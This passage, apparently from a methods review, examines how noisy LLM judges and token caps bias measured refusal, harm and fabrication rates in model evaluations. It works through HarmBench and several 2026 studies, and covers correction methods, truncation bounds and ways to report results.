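How much repeated judging can help depends on how inconsistent the judge is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two small OpenAI models, asked repeatedly which of two fixed responses was better, had average flip rates of about 14% over 29 tasks. The rate reached 56% on one reasoning task. The models were comparing quality, and judges are probably more consistent on clear refusals.

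This noise is often small in an average over many responses. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini judge 200 responses per task ten times each. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. That is narrow enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

Having the judge reread only the flagged responses can greatly reduce false positives in an any-of-k rate. If the judge randomly flags 2% of harmless responses and the evaluator counts only those it flags twice, the false flag rate falls to 0.04%, and the false any-of-100 rate falls from 87% to 4%. A random miss rate of 10% would rise to 19%, but this matters little when a prompt has several harmful responses. If the judge flags the same 2% of harmless responses every time, the second reading does not lower the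 false flag rate.

Using several judges doesn't guarantee correct labels. On some of the harmful requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four judges agreed almost unanimously but consistently contradicted the human labels.

### What human labels add

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people labeled only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The paper reverses the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but it also describes the lowest harm scores as the most common, which fits the counts. For one small model, the method that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false flags and the lowest afterwards.

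The paper also found that other judges did little better than chance on responses that the first judge had already flagged. Those responses leave out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. People didn't label any unflagged responses, so the data can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. Someone still has to read them, because more draws also produce more false flags, but the amount of reading is often manageable. With 50 prompts, 100 draws each and a false positive rate of 2%, there are only about 100 false flags, and the person checking can move on to the next prompt after finding one genuine case.

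For a behaviour rate, the evaluator needs labels for a random sample that includes unflagged responses. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan–Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, which estimates the true rate as

human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other responses − judge's rate in the sample).

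With λ = 1, this subtracts the judge's average error in the sample from its overall rate. When the judge's labels are less informative, a smaller λ gives them less weight. Because the method doesn't divide by J, a poor judge doesn't produce extreme estimates.

Their formulas give these results for the earlier example, with a true rate of 3.4%, about 10,000 judged responses and 200 random human labels:

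| Estimate | Standard error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 0.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Human labels alone | 1.3 points | none |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.2 points | close to none |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1.1 points | none |
| Prediction-powered, best λ (about 0.6) | 0.9 points | close to none |

The raw rate looks the most precise, but it is the only estimate with a substantial systematic error. With the best λ, 200 human labels used with the judge are about as informative as 425 human labels without it.

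Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it still works when the labeled sample has a different true rate from the responses under test, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the true rates differ. Fiedler's results show that the TPR and FPR can change too, so the safer choice is to label a new random sample from each model and use the prediction-powered estimate.

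### Whether to improve the judge or add draws

In the example, the judge's systematic error of 1.6 points equals the random error from about 190 independent responses. An evaluator who already has 1,000 responses will gain more from checking the judge than from taking another 1,000. With only 50 responses, the random error is about twice the judge's error, so more draws are worth taking first.

Before increasing k for an any-of-k rate, the evaluator can multiply k by the FPR to get the expected number of false flags per prompt. With 100 draws, an FPR of 0.01% gives 0.01 expected false flags, so further draws are useful. An FPR of 2% gives 2, so the evaluator needs to check flagged responses before drawing more.

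Using human labels to correct a judge's errors is sometimes less precise than using them to estimate the rate directly. Lee and colleagues compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with a direct estimate from the same number of human labels. If the true rate is 50% and the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of response, the judge has to be right more than 85% of the time for the corrected estimate to be more precise, even with unlimited judged responses. For a true rate near 3%, it has to be right about 97% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot responses was accurate enough.

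If the judge has the same error rates on two versions of a model, the FPR cancels when the evaluator subtracts one measured rate from the other, and the measured difference is J times the true one. With a J of 0.88, a true difference of three points appears as 2.6, and more draws can help detect it. If the judge misreads one version's style more often, the errors no longer cancel, and the measured difference can have the wrong sign.

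## How a token cap changes the behaviour that is counted

A judge can label only the text it receives, and a token cap may cut off the behaviour being measured. Suppose a model answers a history question in about 900 tokens each time and ends with a list of invented references. With a cap of 512 tokens, the output stops before the list. The measured fabrication rate is then zero however many samples are drawn, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

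### When the behaviour becomes visible

For each response, let V be the number of tokens the model has written when the judge could first detect the behaviour. If the behaviour never appears, V is infinite. At a cap of C tokens, the measured rate is

R(C) = P(V ≤ C),

the probability that the behaviour becomes visible by token C. Without a cap, the rate would be the probability that V is finite. The gap between the two is systematic error.

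If R(C) is small but not zero, more draws will eventually reveal the behaviour, but the extra draws can use more tokens than the cap saves. Suppose a model fabricates in 10% of its full responses to a prompt, and only one in twenty of those fabrications appears within the first 512 tokens. The measured rate at that cap is 0.5%, so an evaluator needs 598 draws for a 95% chance of seeing a fabrication, compared with 29 without the cap. If full responses average 1,500 tokens, the 29 uncapped draws use about 43,500 tokens, while the 598 capped draws use up to 306,000, about seven times as many.

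Fabrications can also be spread through a response. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being fabricated, a response with 40 claims has a 55% chance of containing at least one fabrication (1 − 0.98⁴⁰, the any-of-k formula with claims in place of draws). Its first ten claims have an 18% chance. A cap that stops the response after ten claims therefore reduces the share of responses with a fabrication by two thirds, although 2% of claims are fabricated either way.

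The same cap can hide a difference between models. If one model usually makes ten claims and another makes 40, 18% of the first model's responses and 55% of the second's contain an invention. A cap that stops both after ten claims gives 18% for each, but a user who reads full answers will encounter an invention about three times as often with the second model.

A model normally has no information about the cap, so the first 512 tokens of a 2,000-token response are the text that a 512-token cap would have produced. An evaluator can therefore estimate R(C) at several caps from one set of long responses, by cutting the saved texts at 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens and having the judge label each version. If the rate is still rising at the longest cut, a higher cap would probably give a higher rate.

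### Why the direction of the error depends on the judge

Cutting responses short can lower, but not raise, the number that a judge flags for harmful or invented content, because the judge can miss content that would have appeared after the cap. It can raise the number counted as compliant if the judge looks for refusal phrases and counts every response without one as compliance. Some models discuss a request in general terms for a few hundred tokens before declining, and if the cap comes before the refusal, the judge records compliance.

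Suppose a model gives 100 responses to harmful requests. It refuses in the first sentence of 60 responses and after about 200 tokens in another 20. It gives harmful content within the first 100 tokens of 10 responses, and only after 600 tokens in the last 10.

| Token cap | Compliance according to a refusal-phrase rule | Harmful responses according to a content judge |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 40% | 10% |
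| 512 | 20% | 10% |
| 2,048 | 20% | 20% |

The cap needed for a correct result depends on the judge. The phrase rule and the content judge differ by 30 points at the shortest cap, but at the longest they agree and are both correct. At 512 tokens, the phrase rule is already correct, while the content judge misses half of the harmful responses.

More generally, a short cap lowers the measured rate of behaviours that the judge detects from something present in the output, and raises the measured rate of those it infers from something missing. For example, if an evaluator counts how often a model fails to mention a drug's side effects, and the model lists them last, a short cap cuts them off and the judge counts a careful answer as an omission.

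A cap can also raise the refusal rate. In one of its tests, *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) counts a response to a harmless request as a refusal if no valid answer can be extracted from it. Under that rule, a response that the cap cut off halfway through a correct answer would count as a refusal.

Phrase rules are still in use despite years of criticism. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) detects refusals with a short list of templates, such as "I can't help with that", and unsafe content with separate classifiers. If a token cap cuts off refusals and unsafe content that appear late in a response, both the refusal rate and the unsafe rate come out too low, and the model seems to give more safe, helpful answers than it does.

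A response can also be cut after the model generates it. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tests models on Indian financial regulations, describes two such cuts in its original procedure. The software saved only the first 200, 300 or 500 characters of each response, depending on the script, and the judge then read at most 500 characters of the saved text. Of 4,128 judged responses, 13.4% were exactly as long as the limit on saved text, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the figure was 31.1%. When the researchers used only responses that these limits had not shortened, the overall pattern of results held, although some ranks and margins changed. An evaluator who raises the token cap without checking what the judge receives may see no change in the results, because later limits may still shorten the text.

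### HarmBench and the 512-token cap

The warning about caps in refusal research goes back to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the HarmBench collection of harmful requests, which several of the studies above use. The researchers compared 18 methods of provoking harmful answers on 33 models and defenses, and found that changing the number of generated tokens could change a method's measured success rate by up to 30%. Earlier papers had used different numbers of tokens, which they said made comparisons between those papers "effectively meaningless".

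The 30% applies to the phrase matching that earlier papers used. With a plain phrase rule and identical text up to the cap, raising the cap cannot raise the attack's success rate, because the longer response still contains any refusal phrase that appeared in the shorter one. A study with a shorter cap would therefore tend to report a higher success rate for the same attack and model.

Mazeika and colleagues responded by training a classifier, based on Llama 2 13B, to judge whether the response exhibits the harmful behaviour. They also fixed the output length at 512 tokens so that the measured rate would stabilise. Larsen's study used the same cap two years later.

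HarmBench's cap of 512 tokens was reasonable for what it measures. A response counts as a success if it is clearly an attempt to fulfil the request, even if the attempt fails. If someone asks for malicious software, code that doesn't work still counts. An attempt is often obvious within a few hundred tokens, long before the response is complete. The test for copyrighted text is stricter because the text itself has to appear, so a long introduction could push it past the cap.

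Mazeika and colleagues also checked their classifier on responses that begin with a refusal and then carry out the request anyway. The cap matters most for these responses. A phrase rule labels them refusals at any length, and a content judge does the same if the cap cuts them off before the harmful part.

Current models often write more than 512 tokens even when the question is simple. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models who invented things such as the radio and the telephone. The average response was 174 tokens for GPT-4o mini, 341 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 813 for GLM-5.1 and 1,295 for Qwen3.6 Plus, and it exceeded 512 tokens for seven of the eleven models. These averages are imperfect measures of visible text, since one model averaged 1,520 tokens, above the study's stated cap of 1,500. The prompts were also in twelve languages, some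 of which take more tokens to say the same thing. Even so, a cap of 512 would probably cut off many ordinary answers from these models.

On a refusal test, a token cap mostly truncates the answers to harmful requests, because refusals tend to be short enough to finish. Suppose a model briefly refuses 85 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 15. If the cap truncates 10 of those answers, the overall truncation rate is only 10%, but two thirds of the answers are incomplete. An evaluator should therefore report the truncation rate separately for refusals and for all other responses.

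### Reasoning that uses up the allowance

Many products hide a reasoning model's intermediate steps from the user, but these steps usually count toward the same token cap, C, as the answer. If the steps take r tokens, the answer can have at most C − r, and if r reaches C there is no answer.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3 8B on school mathematics problems with reasoning switched on and a cap of 256 tokens. Every response reached the cap, and the average answer length was zero tokens. The measured accuracy was still 8.4%, presumably because the scoring software found some correct numbers in the unfinished reasoning.

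How an evaluation treats an empty answer can matter more than how the model behaves. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and gives a harmful answer to the other 10%, but finishes only a quarter of its responses, and the rest are empty. If finishing has nothing to do with refusing, the results are:

| Treatment of empty answers | Reported result | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Content judge finds no harm | 2.5% harmful | 10% |
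| Phrase rule finds no refusal | 77.5% compliance | 10% |
| Evaluator counts them as refusals | 97.5% refusal | 90% |

Dropping the empty answers wouldn't reliably fix these errors, because whether a response finishes probably depends on the behaviour being counted. A model may refuse a forbidden request after a few lines of reasoning, whereas working out a detailed answer takes more tokens. The refusal rate among finished responses would then be too high.

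*The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of exhausted token allowances. They ran Qwen3 8B on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set, with reasoning on and off and the same total token cap for both.

| Token cap | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Responses finished, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% | 1.4% |
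| 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% | 37.4% |

Reasoning did not make the model worse at mathematics. At 512 tokens, 99.0% of the finished responses were correct, compared with 31.8% of the unfinished ones. The overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how many responses finished:

accuracy = F × a_c + (1 − F) × a_t,

where F is the share of finished responses, a_c is the accuracy of finished responses and a_t is the accuracy of truncated ones. Here 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% gives the observed 56.9%.

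Nie and colleagues measured accuracy, but the same equation holds for any label, including refusal and fabrication. It gives the measured refusal rate if the accuracies of finished and truncated responses are replaced with their refusal rates. However, the refusal rate of truncated responses reflects how the judge labels fragments and empty text. In the table of empty answers, it is 0% or 100% depending on the rule.

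A larger model may need a higher cap. With Qwen3.5 27B, only 0.7% of reasoning responses finished within 512 tokens, and accuracy at that cap was 18.4% with reasoning and 95.5% without. At 4,096 tokens, accuracy was still lower with reasoning (87.5%) than without (98.0%). An evaluator who sets the cap on a small model and keeps it for larger ones could mistake longer reasoning for a change in behaviour.

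The prompt may matter as much as the cap. Verma also tested Qwen3 8B on GSM8K without extended reasoning, and 59.2% of responses reached a 256-token cap. Nie and colleagues used the same model, problems and cap, but about 11% of their responses reached it. Measured accuracy was 51.6% in Verma's test and 87.5% in theirs. Both studies used greedy decoding, so the difference in response length must have another cause, perhaps the wording of the prompt. With a 512-token cap, the two results were about one point apart.

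### The audit that switched reasoning off

The problem appears in an audit by Guey and colleagues, who tested whether a model credits different inventors when the question is in a different language. They sent 1,380 prompts about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries to eleven models, with five draws per prompt, a temperature of 0.7 and a cap of 1,500 tokens for most models.

With reasoning on, GLM-5.1 completed only about 23% of its answers and MiniMax M2.7 about 80%. The rest were cut off or empty because reasoning had used up the available tokens. Guey and colleagues switched reasoning off for both models, raised MiniMax's cap to 3,000 tokens and generated the answers again. Completion rates rose to about 95% for GLM-5.1 and 99% for MiniMax.

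Turning off extended reasoning fixed the missing answers, but it meant the audit measured these two models without it, while the other nine kept their original settings. A model that reasons first might recall more rival inventors or settle more firmly on one. GLM-5.1 had the lowest rate of answers that presented a single inventor as settled fact, at 0.7%, but that figure doesn't show how it would have ranked with reasoning on. Raising GLM-5.1's cap and leaving reasoning on would have preserved its usual mode, at a higher cost.

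Leaving the original answers in place would have been worse, because truncation would tend to raise the rate of single-inventor answers. The audit recorded whether an answer mentioned any rival to the inventor it credited, and an answer cut off after the first name could look as if the model had left out the others.

The change probably had little effect on the study's main finding. Models had about 80% higher odds of naming an inventor when asked in the language associated with that inventor. When Guey and colleagues left out one model at a time, the increase stayed between 71% and 91%. They did not report the result with both altered models left out together, but nothing suggests that it depends on them. The change matters more for comparisons between individual models.

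The repair could add its own bias, because the analysis used the "cleanest available answer" when there were several attempts at the same draw. If a model's short answers are more likely to finish, this choice favours short answers, which name fewer people. The effect should be small here because nearly all of the new answers were complete. It would be much larger if an evaluator kept redrawing GLM-5.1 with reasoning on until each prompt had a complete answer.

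### How the cap changes a ranking

The same token cap affects models differently. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models at seven caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens, on three sets of mathematics and science questions. Like Nie and colleagues, they measured accuracy, not refusal. They collected 56,476 responses, one for each combination of model, question and cap, and scored truncated responses as wrong.

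At the highest cap, Qwen3 32B was still cut off on 59.7% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, while Llama 3.3 70B was cut off on 0.5%. If these had been harmful requests and the judge had looked for harmful content, a lower measured rate of harmful responses for Qwen would have been weak evidence about its safety training, because more than half of its responses would have been incomplete.

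The cap also affected which model scored highest. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS 20B scored highest of all the models from 512 tokens upward. Limiting the comparison to questions that all four models had finished removed some of the reversals and introduced others. On competition mathematics at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B scored highest across all questions, at about 71%, but Qwen3 32B scored highest on the questions that every model had finished, at 86.7%.

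Guedes de Souza and Panisson consider it legitimate to measure either what a model can answer within a token budget or what it can answer given enough room. The same holds for behaviour. If a product stops every response at 512 tokens, its users never see a reference invented at token 800, so the rate measured at that cap is the right one for that product. It would be wrong to apply that rate to a product with a longer limit.

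Their other main finding is less convincing. Depending on the model and the test, about 3% to 19% of questions went from a correct answer at one cap to a wrong answer at a higher one, even when they counted only finished responses. They call this overthinking and attribute it to the extra tokens. But a response that finishes in 400 tokens has not used the extra allowance, and at temperature zero it should be the same text whether the cap is 512 or 4,096. More likely, the text changed between runs for other reasons, such as the server load that Thinking Machines Lab described. One response at each cap is not enough to separate an effect of the cap from ordinary variation.

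*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) includes the control that this comparison lacks. The study used repeated draws to select problems by difficulty, then raised the cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens. The truncation rate fell from 9.6% to 3.2%, but 90% of the problems selected at either cap were selected at both. Two runs at the same cap overlapped by 88%, so raising the cap made no more difference than repeating the test. A truncation rate near 10% is therefore a reason to check the result, but it doesn't prove that the result is wrong.

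### Hard caps, stated limits and reasoning effort

Evaluators can shorten a response in three ways that are easy to confuse.

| Setting | What it changes | Can saved long responses show its effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard token cap | Where the text stops | Yes |
| Length limit stated in the prompt | The prompt, and possibly the whole response | No |
| Reasoning-effort setting | How much the model reasons before answering | No |

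A hard cap hides part of the model's behaviour without changing it. If the prompt instead asks for an answer of at most 200 words, the model can adapt to that length, and the per-prompt probability itself may change. In the example with 40 claims, a hard cap after ten claims gives a fabrication rate of 18%. A model asked for ten claims might select its highest-confidence ones. If each had a 1% chance of being invented, the rate would be 9.6%, which would be the true rate for the prompt asking for ten claims.

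Stating a limit in the prompt can also raise the measured rate. The model that put invented references at the end of a 900-token answer might write only 300 tokens when asked to be brief and still include the references. They would then come before the cap, and the measured fabrication rate could go from zero to 100%. Asking for brevity is therefore a poor way to repair a truncated test, because the new rate applies to a different prompt.

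Lowering reasoning effort leaves more of the token cap for the answer, and switching reasoning off leaves all of it. Either change may affect whether the model identifies a request as harmful or a paper as nonexistent. An evaluator who changes the setting should treat the results as a separate condition, with its own draws, and not pool them with the old ones.

Nie and colleagues propose another remedy for runs that use up their token cap. The model first reasons up to one limit. A second pass, with reasoning off and its own limit, then reads that reasoning, finished or not, and writes the answer. On 500 competition problems with a reasoning limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 71.0% when reasoning and answer shared the limit. The method may be good for getting answers, but it is doubtful for measuring refusals, because most users receive the output of a single pass, and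 a model that reads half of an argument for helping might respond differently from one that has finished it.

### Choosing a cap for refusal and fabrication tests

Direct tests of how a cap changes refusal rates seem to be rare. HarmBench's 2024 result concerns phrase matching on models of that time. The 2026 experiments by Verma, Nie and colleagues, and Guedes de Souza and Panisson varied the cap on newer models, but they measured accuracy, so they don't show how many refusal labels a higher cap would change.

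How much a token cap affects the measured fabrication rate depends mainly on where inventions occur in a response. An evaluator could test this with little compute by generating long responses once to Naboulsi's questions, for which no correct citation exists. The evaluator could then cut the responses at several lengths and record how many contain a citation at each. A cap of 512 tokens could hide nearly all of the fabrication if most models list their references at the end, but it may have little effect if they cite throughout.

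The caps in published work vary widely. HarmBench uses 512 tokens, and Guey and colleagues used 1,500 for most models. The default in *LongBench Pro* (2026), a test of how well models handle very long documents, is about 8,000. Its developers found that some reasoning models often exceed this, which would have caused many failures, so they raised the limit to about 32,000. They also had to shorten the documents for some models, because the input and output share a model's context window. Raising a cap can therefore change a very long prompt.

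Verma advises against accepting a tool's default cap without measuring its effect. The alternative is to try increasing caps on a separate set of prompts until almost no responses reach the cap and the score stops changing. In Verma's test without extended reasoning, the steps were:

| Token cap | Responses that reached the cap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
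| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

The score levels off at about 512 tokens for this combination of model, prompt and task. Even a different prompt can move that point, so the calibration has to use prompts like those in the real test. Verma also recommends reporting the cap, the typical and longest response lengths, the share of responses that reached the cap and the conditions that stop generation.

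A score that stays level as the cap changes is weaker evidence that the cap is high enough when measuring a rare behaviour than when measuring accuracy. A truncation rate of 0.2% can move an accuracy of 93% by at most 0.2 percentage points. But if a model fabricates in one response out of a thousand, mostly in its longest ones, the truncated 0.2% could contain every fabrication. The evaluator then needs to raise the cap for at least the truncated prompts or read what the model wrote before reaching it.

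Comparisons can be less sensitive to the cap than the scores are. *CleanScore* (2026) compares models on published mathematics problems and on freshly written versions of them. In the original run, the cap cut off about 10% to 26% of responses, depending on the model and version. A second run of two Qwen models used a cap of 768 tokens and also accepted a wider range of answer formats. Truncation disappeared, and Qwen2.5 7B's score on the published problems rose from 71% to 93%, though the change in accepted formats may explain part of the rise. The gap between published and fresh problems stayed small because the cap had affected both versions about equally.

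A token cap may not affect two versions of a model equally. If a new version refuses as often as the old one but writes answers that are twice as long, the cap cuts off more of the harmful or fabricated content that comes late in its answers. The measured rates of harm and fabrication then fall, and the update looks like an improvement. Comparing the two versions' answer lengths and truncation rates first would reveal the problem.

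## How to score responses that were cut off

A few responses usually still reach the token cap after it is raised, and the evaluator has to decide how to count them. Suppose that, of 200 draws taken to measure fabrication, 18 finish with a fabrication, 122 finish without one, and 60 reach the cap with no fabrication so far.

### What each scoring rule assumes

Any rate for the 200 draws depends on an assumption about the 60 truncated ones.

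| Treatment of the 60 draws | Calculation | Fabrication rate | Assumed rate among the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count fabrication as absent | 18 / 200 | 9% | 0% |
| Drop them | 18 / 140 | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Count fabrication as present | 78 / 200 | 39% | 100% |

Dropping the 60 truncated responses gives the right rate only if they would have contained fabrications as often as the finished ones. Long responses contain more claims, so they probably contain fabrications more often, in which case 12.9% is too low. On a refusal test, dropping truncated responses tends to make the rate too high. In the earlier example, the cap cut off 10 of 15 answers but none of the 85 brief refusals, so dropping those 10 raises the refusal rate from 85% to 94.4%.

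The evaluator can also have the judge label whatever text is visible. Here that gives 9% again, because the 60 fragments contain no fabrications. If five of them contained fabrications, the rate would be 23/200, or 11.5%, and there would be no good reason to ignore those five. Judging fragments works well for content that later text can't undo, such as harmful instructions. It is less reliable for refusals, because a model may begin by refusing and then carry out the request.

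The remaining option is to continue the truncated responses under a higher cap. This takes more work, but it replaces the assumption with data.

### Why a fresh draw is not a replacement

A test script may automatically retry any response that reaches the cap. Retrying until a response finishes keeps only responses that fit within the cap, just as dropping truncated responses does, so the rate again averages 12.9%. The script would need about 286 draws to collect 200 finished responses. The saved results would show no truncation, which makes the bias harder to notice than if the evaluator had openly dropped the 60 truncated draws.

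Retrying under a higher cap only partly solves the problem. Suppose 40% of the truncated responses would have gone on to include a fabrication. If all 200 responses had finished, the rate would be 9% + 0.3 × 40%, or 21%. Sixty fresh draws under a very high cap would also average about 21%, because most of them would be short, as the model's responses usually are. They would add about 12.6 fabrications to the original 18, for a rate of 15.3%. This rate is too low because a short response can enter the results on either the first draw or the retry, while a long one can enter only on the retry. To avoid this, the evaluator has to either continue the same 60 responses or discard all 200 and start again with the higher cap.

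### The range of possible rates

The 9% and 39% in the table are the lowest and highest rates that the 200 complete responses could have had. Economists often call such limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who developed them for data with missing outcomes. If v is the share of draws with a visible fabrication and u is the share that reach the cap without one, the rate for complete responses lies between v and v + u.

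Ten times as many draws would not narrow this range. If the proportions stayed the same, 2,000 draws would include 180 finished responses with a fabrication and 600 unresolved ones, which again gives 9% to 39%. The extra draws reduce only the sampling error at each end. Extending the range to the lower Wilson limit for 9% and the upper Wilson limit for 39% gives 5.8% to 45.9% for 200 draws and 7.8% to 41.2% for 2,000. More draws can't shrink the range below 30 percentage points, because 30% of the draws are unresolved.

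Truncation affects an any-of-k rate more. One visible fabrication is enough to count a prompt as fabricated, but if none is visible and any draw reached the cap, the prompt's result is unknown. If 5% of draws are truncated, about 40% of prompts will have at least one truncated draw with ten draws per prompt, and 99% will with a hundred. A majority label is less sensitive. For example, if three of five draws are finished refusals, the majority is refusal whatever the other two contain.

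The ranges also add up when you compare two models. If each has 30% of its draws unresolved, the range for the difference between their rates is 60 points wide, even before accounting for random error.

### Continuing a truncated response

A model generates each token based only on the prompt and the text so far. If the evaluator gives it the same prompt and the saved fragment under the same settings, the completed response has the same probabilities as if the cap had been higher from the start. This requires an interface that can extend an unfinished response. For a reasoning model, the saved text must also include the reasoning, which some providers don't release. Sending "please continue" as a new message is not equivalent because it changes the prompt.

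The evaluator can continue a random sample of the 60 responses instead of all of them. If 8 out of 20 sampled responses turn out to contain a fabrication, applying that 40% to all 60 gives an overall rate of 21%. The Wilson interval for 8 out of 20 runs from 22% to 61%, so the range for the 200 responses narrows from 9–39% to about 16–27%. Twenty continuations therefore narrow the range far more than 1,800 extra draws under the old cap would.

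Some responses never finish, however high the cap. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B sometimes fell into a loop on harmful requests and produced endless accent marks. Such a response should be scored in its own category, because it neither refuses the request nor answers it.

### The truncation audit in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

Wang and colleagues checked whether truncation had distorted their difficulty ratings. They looked at all 36 combinations of their nine reference models and four categories. The truncation rate was highest, at 22.9%, for the looping Qwen model on harmful requests.

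For each combination, they multiplied the truncation rate by the gap in pass rate between truncated and finished draws. They describe the product as an upper bound on the error that truncation could cause. They flagged any combination where it reached 0.04, or four percentage points. Only the looping model on harmful requests exceeded the threshold, at 0.10. They conclude that the token cap did not bias the difficulty ratings.

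The product is not an upper bound, however. Let r be the truncation rate, f the pass rate of finished draws and g the pass rate that the judge gives to truncated ones. The pass rate over all draws is

(1 − r)f + rg = f + r(g − f).

The last term, the truncation rate times the gap, is how much the result would change if the evaluator dropped the truncated draws. It equals the error only if those draws would have passed at the same rate as the finished ones if they had been completed.

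Suppose a fraction r of responses are cut off, and the scoring method treats them as having a pass rate of g. If their true pass rate is h, the error is r(g − h). Since h could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the error could be as large as r times the larger of g and 1 − g, which is always at least r/2.

In the 200-draw example, the truncation rate is 30% and the gap between truncated and finished draws is 12.9 points, so their product is 0.039, or 3.9 points. The example would pass the audit, although its possible rates span 30 points.

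In 28 of the 36 combinations, the truncation rate is at most 3.2%, so truncation can't have moved the pass rate by four points and the paper's conclusion holds. The other eight have truncation rates of at least 8.6%, so without further assumptions, truncation could have moved each of their pass rates by more than four points, although the audit flags only one. Five of the eight involve harmful requests and three involve following instructions.

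For harmful requests, a fragment that already contains harmful content can't become safe, so only fragments judged safe can have the wrong label. The largest possible error is therefore the truncation rate times the share of fragments judged safe. For example, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a truncation rate of 14.0% and a 12-point gap between the safe rates of its finished responses and its fragments. The product of those two figures is 1.7%. If, for illustration, 70% of its finished responses and 58% of its fragments were judged safe, the cap could have hidden harmful content in up to 8.1% of all draws, almost five times that product.

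Wang and colleagues argue that their figure is conservative because a fragment often shows whether the response will pass. This is plausible for many fragments, and continuing a random sample of them would test it. They also argue that a shift below 0.04 is within the noise of the difficulty estimates. But truncation can push all the draws in the same direction, so its effect may not average out over many draws the way noise tends to.

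Wang and colleagues repeated the audit on five new models, including two that reason at length. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus on the user-pressure test, a cap of 24,287 tokens reduced the truncation rate from 95.7% to 8.1%. After this and other fixes, the number of flagged combinations fell from eight to three out of 20. The worst was Phi-4-reasoning-plus on instruction following, where 48.5% of draws were still truncated and the pass rate over all draws was about 22 points below the rate for finished draws. They acknowledge that this bias is not negligible and plan to rerun the test with a higher cap.

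A draw can also be lost after the model has finished its response. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues excluded draws when their software couldn't read the judge's verdict. Excluding these draws is harmless if unreadable verdicts are rare or random, but it biases the rate if they are more common for one kind of response.

### Three ways to compare models

When several models answer the same prompts, dropping truncated responses can leave a different set of prompts for each model. Guedes de Souza and Panisson therefore report accuracy in three ways.

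| Questions included | What the score measures | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, with truncated responses wrong | What a user gets at that cap | Models that answer briefly |
| Questions that the model itself finished | How often its finished answers are right | Questions that it can answer briefly |
| Questions that all four models finished | Each model's accuracy on identical questions | Questions that every model can answer briefly |

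Accuracy on a model's finished questions is biased upward, because those questions tend to be easier for that model. Using only questions that every model finished makes the comparison fairer, but those questions may be unlike the full test. On GPQA-Diamond, with a cap of 4,096 tokens, only 71 of the 198 questions were finished by all four models. GPT-OSS 20B scored 51.0% on the full set and 85.9% on those 71.

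The model that writes the most largely determines which questions remain. Qwen3 32B finished only about 80 of the 198, so the shared set could not have been much larger than 71. Replacing Qwen with a model that writes less would probably add harder questions and lower the other models' scores, even though their answers would not change. Guedes de Souza and Panisson mark results as unreliable when fewer than 30 questions remain.

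Refusals are short, so on a refusal test the prompts that every model finishes would mostly be those that every model refuses. Scoring only these prompts would make the models look more alike than they are, so this shared set is useful for checking a ranking but is a poor basis for a refusal rate.

Repeated draws shrink the shared set further. If each draw has a 90% chance of finishing, independently of the others, four models with ten draws each will finish all 40 draws on only 1.5% of prompts. An evaluator who takes many draws per prompt would do better to compare each model's range of possible rates.

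### A reporting example from contract review

Sometimes the range is narrow enough to settle a comparison. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave ten systems 123 contracts and asked whether each contract supported, contradicted or did not mention each of 17 statements. The two smallest models, from the Qwen 3.5 family, had 32,768 tokens per response for their reasoning and labels. The 4-billion-parameter version ran out of tokens on six contracts and the 9-billion version on one, and those responses contained no labels.

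Zhang and colleagues counted all the missing labels as wrong, which gives the lowest possible accuracy. They then calculated the highest possible accuracy by counting them all as right.

| Model | Missing labels, out of 2,091 | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 102 | 74.22% | 79.10% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 17 | 79.15% | 79.96% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 82.54%, so truncation can't explain why it beat both Qwen models. But Jev, a system that chooses from a fixed set of answers, scored 77.38%, which is inside the range for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Zhang and colleagues would need the missing labels to say whether Jev or that model was more accurate on these contracts.

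They applied the same method to a stricter measure, which gave a model credit for a statement only if all 12 of its responses were correct. The smaller Qwen model met this standard on 17 of 30 statements, and the missing answers could have raised that to 19 at most. The larger model's count was 18 however the missing answers were scored, because the two statements with missing answers also had wrong answers.

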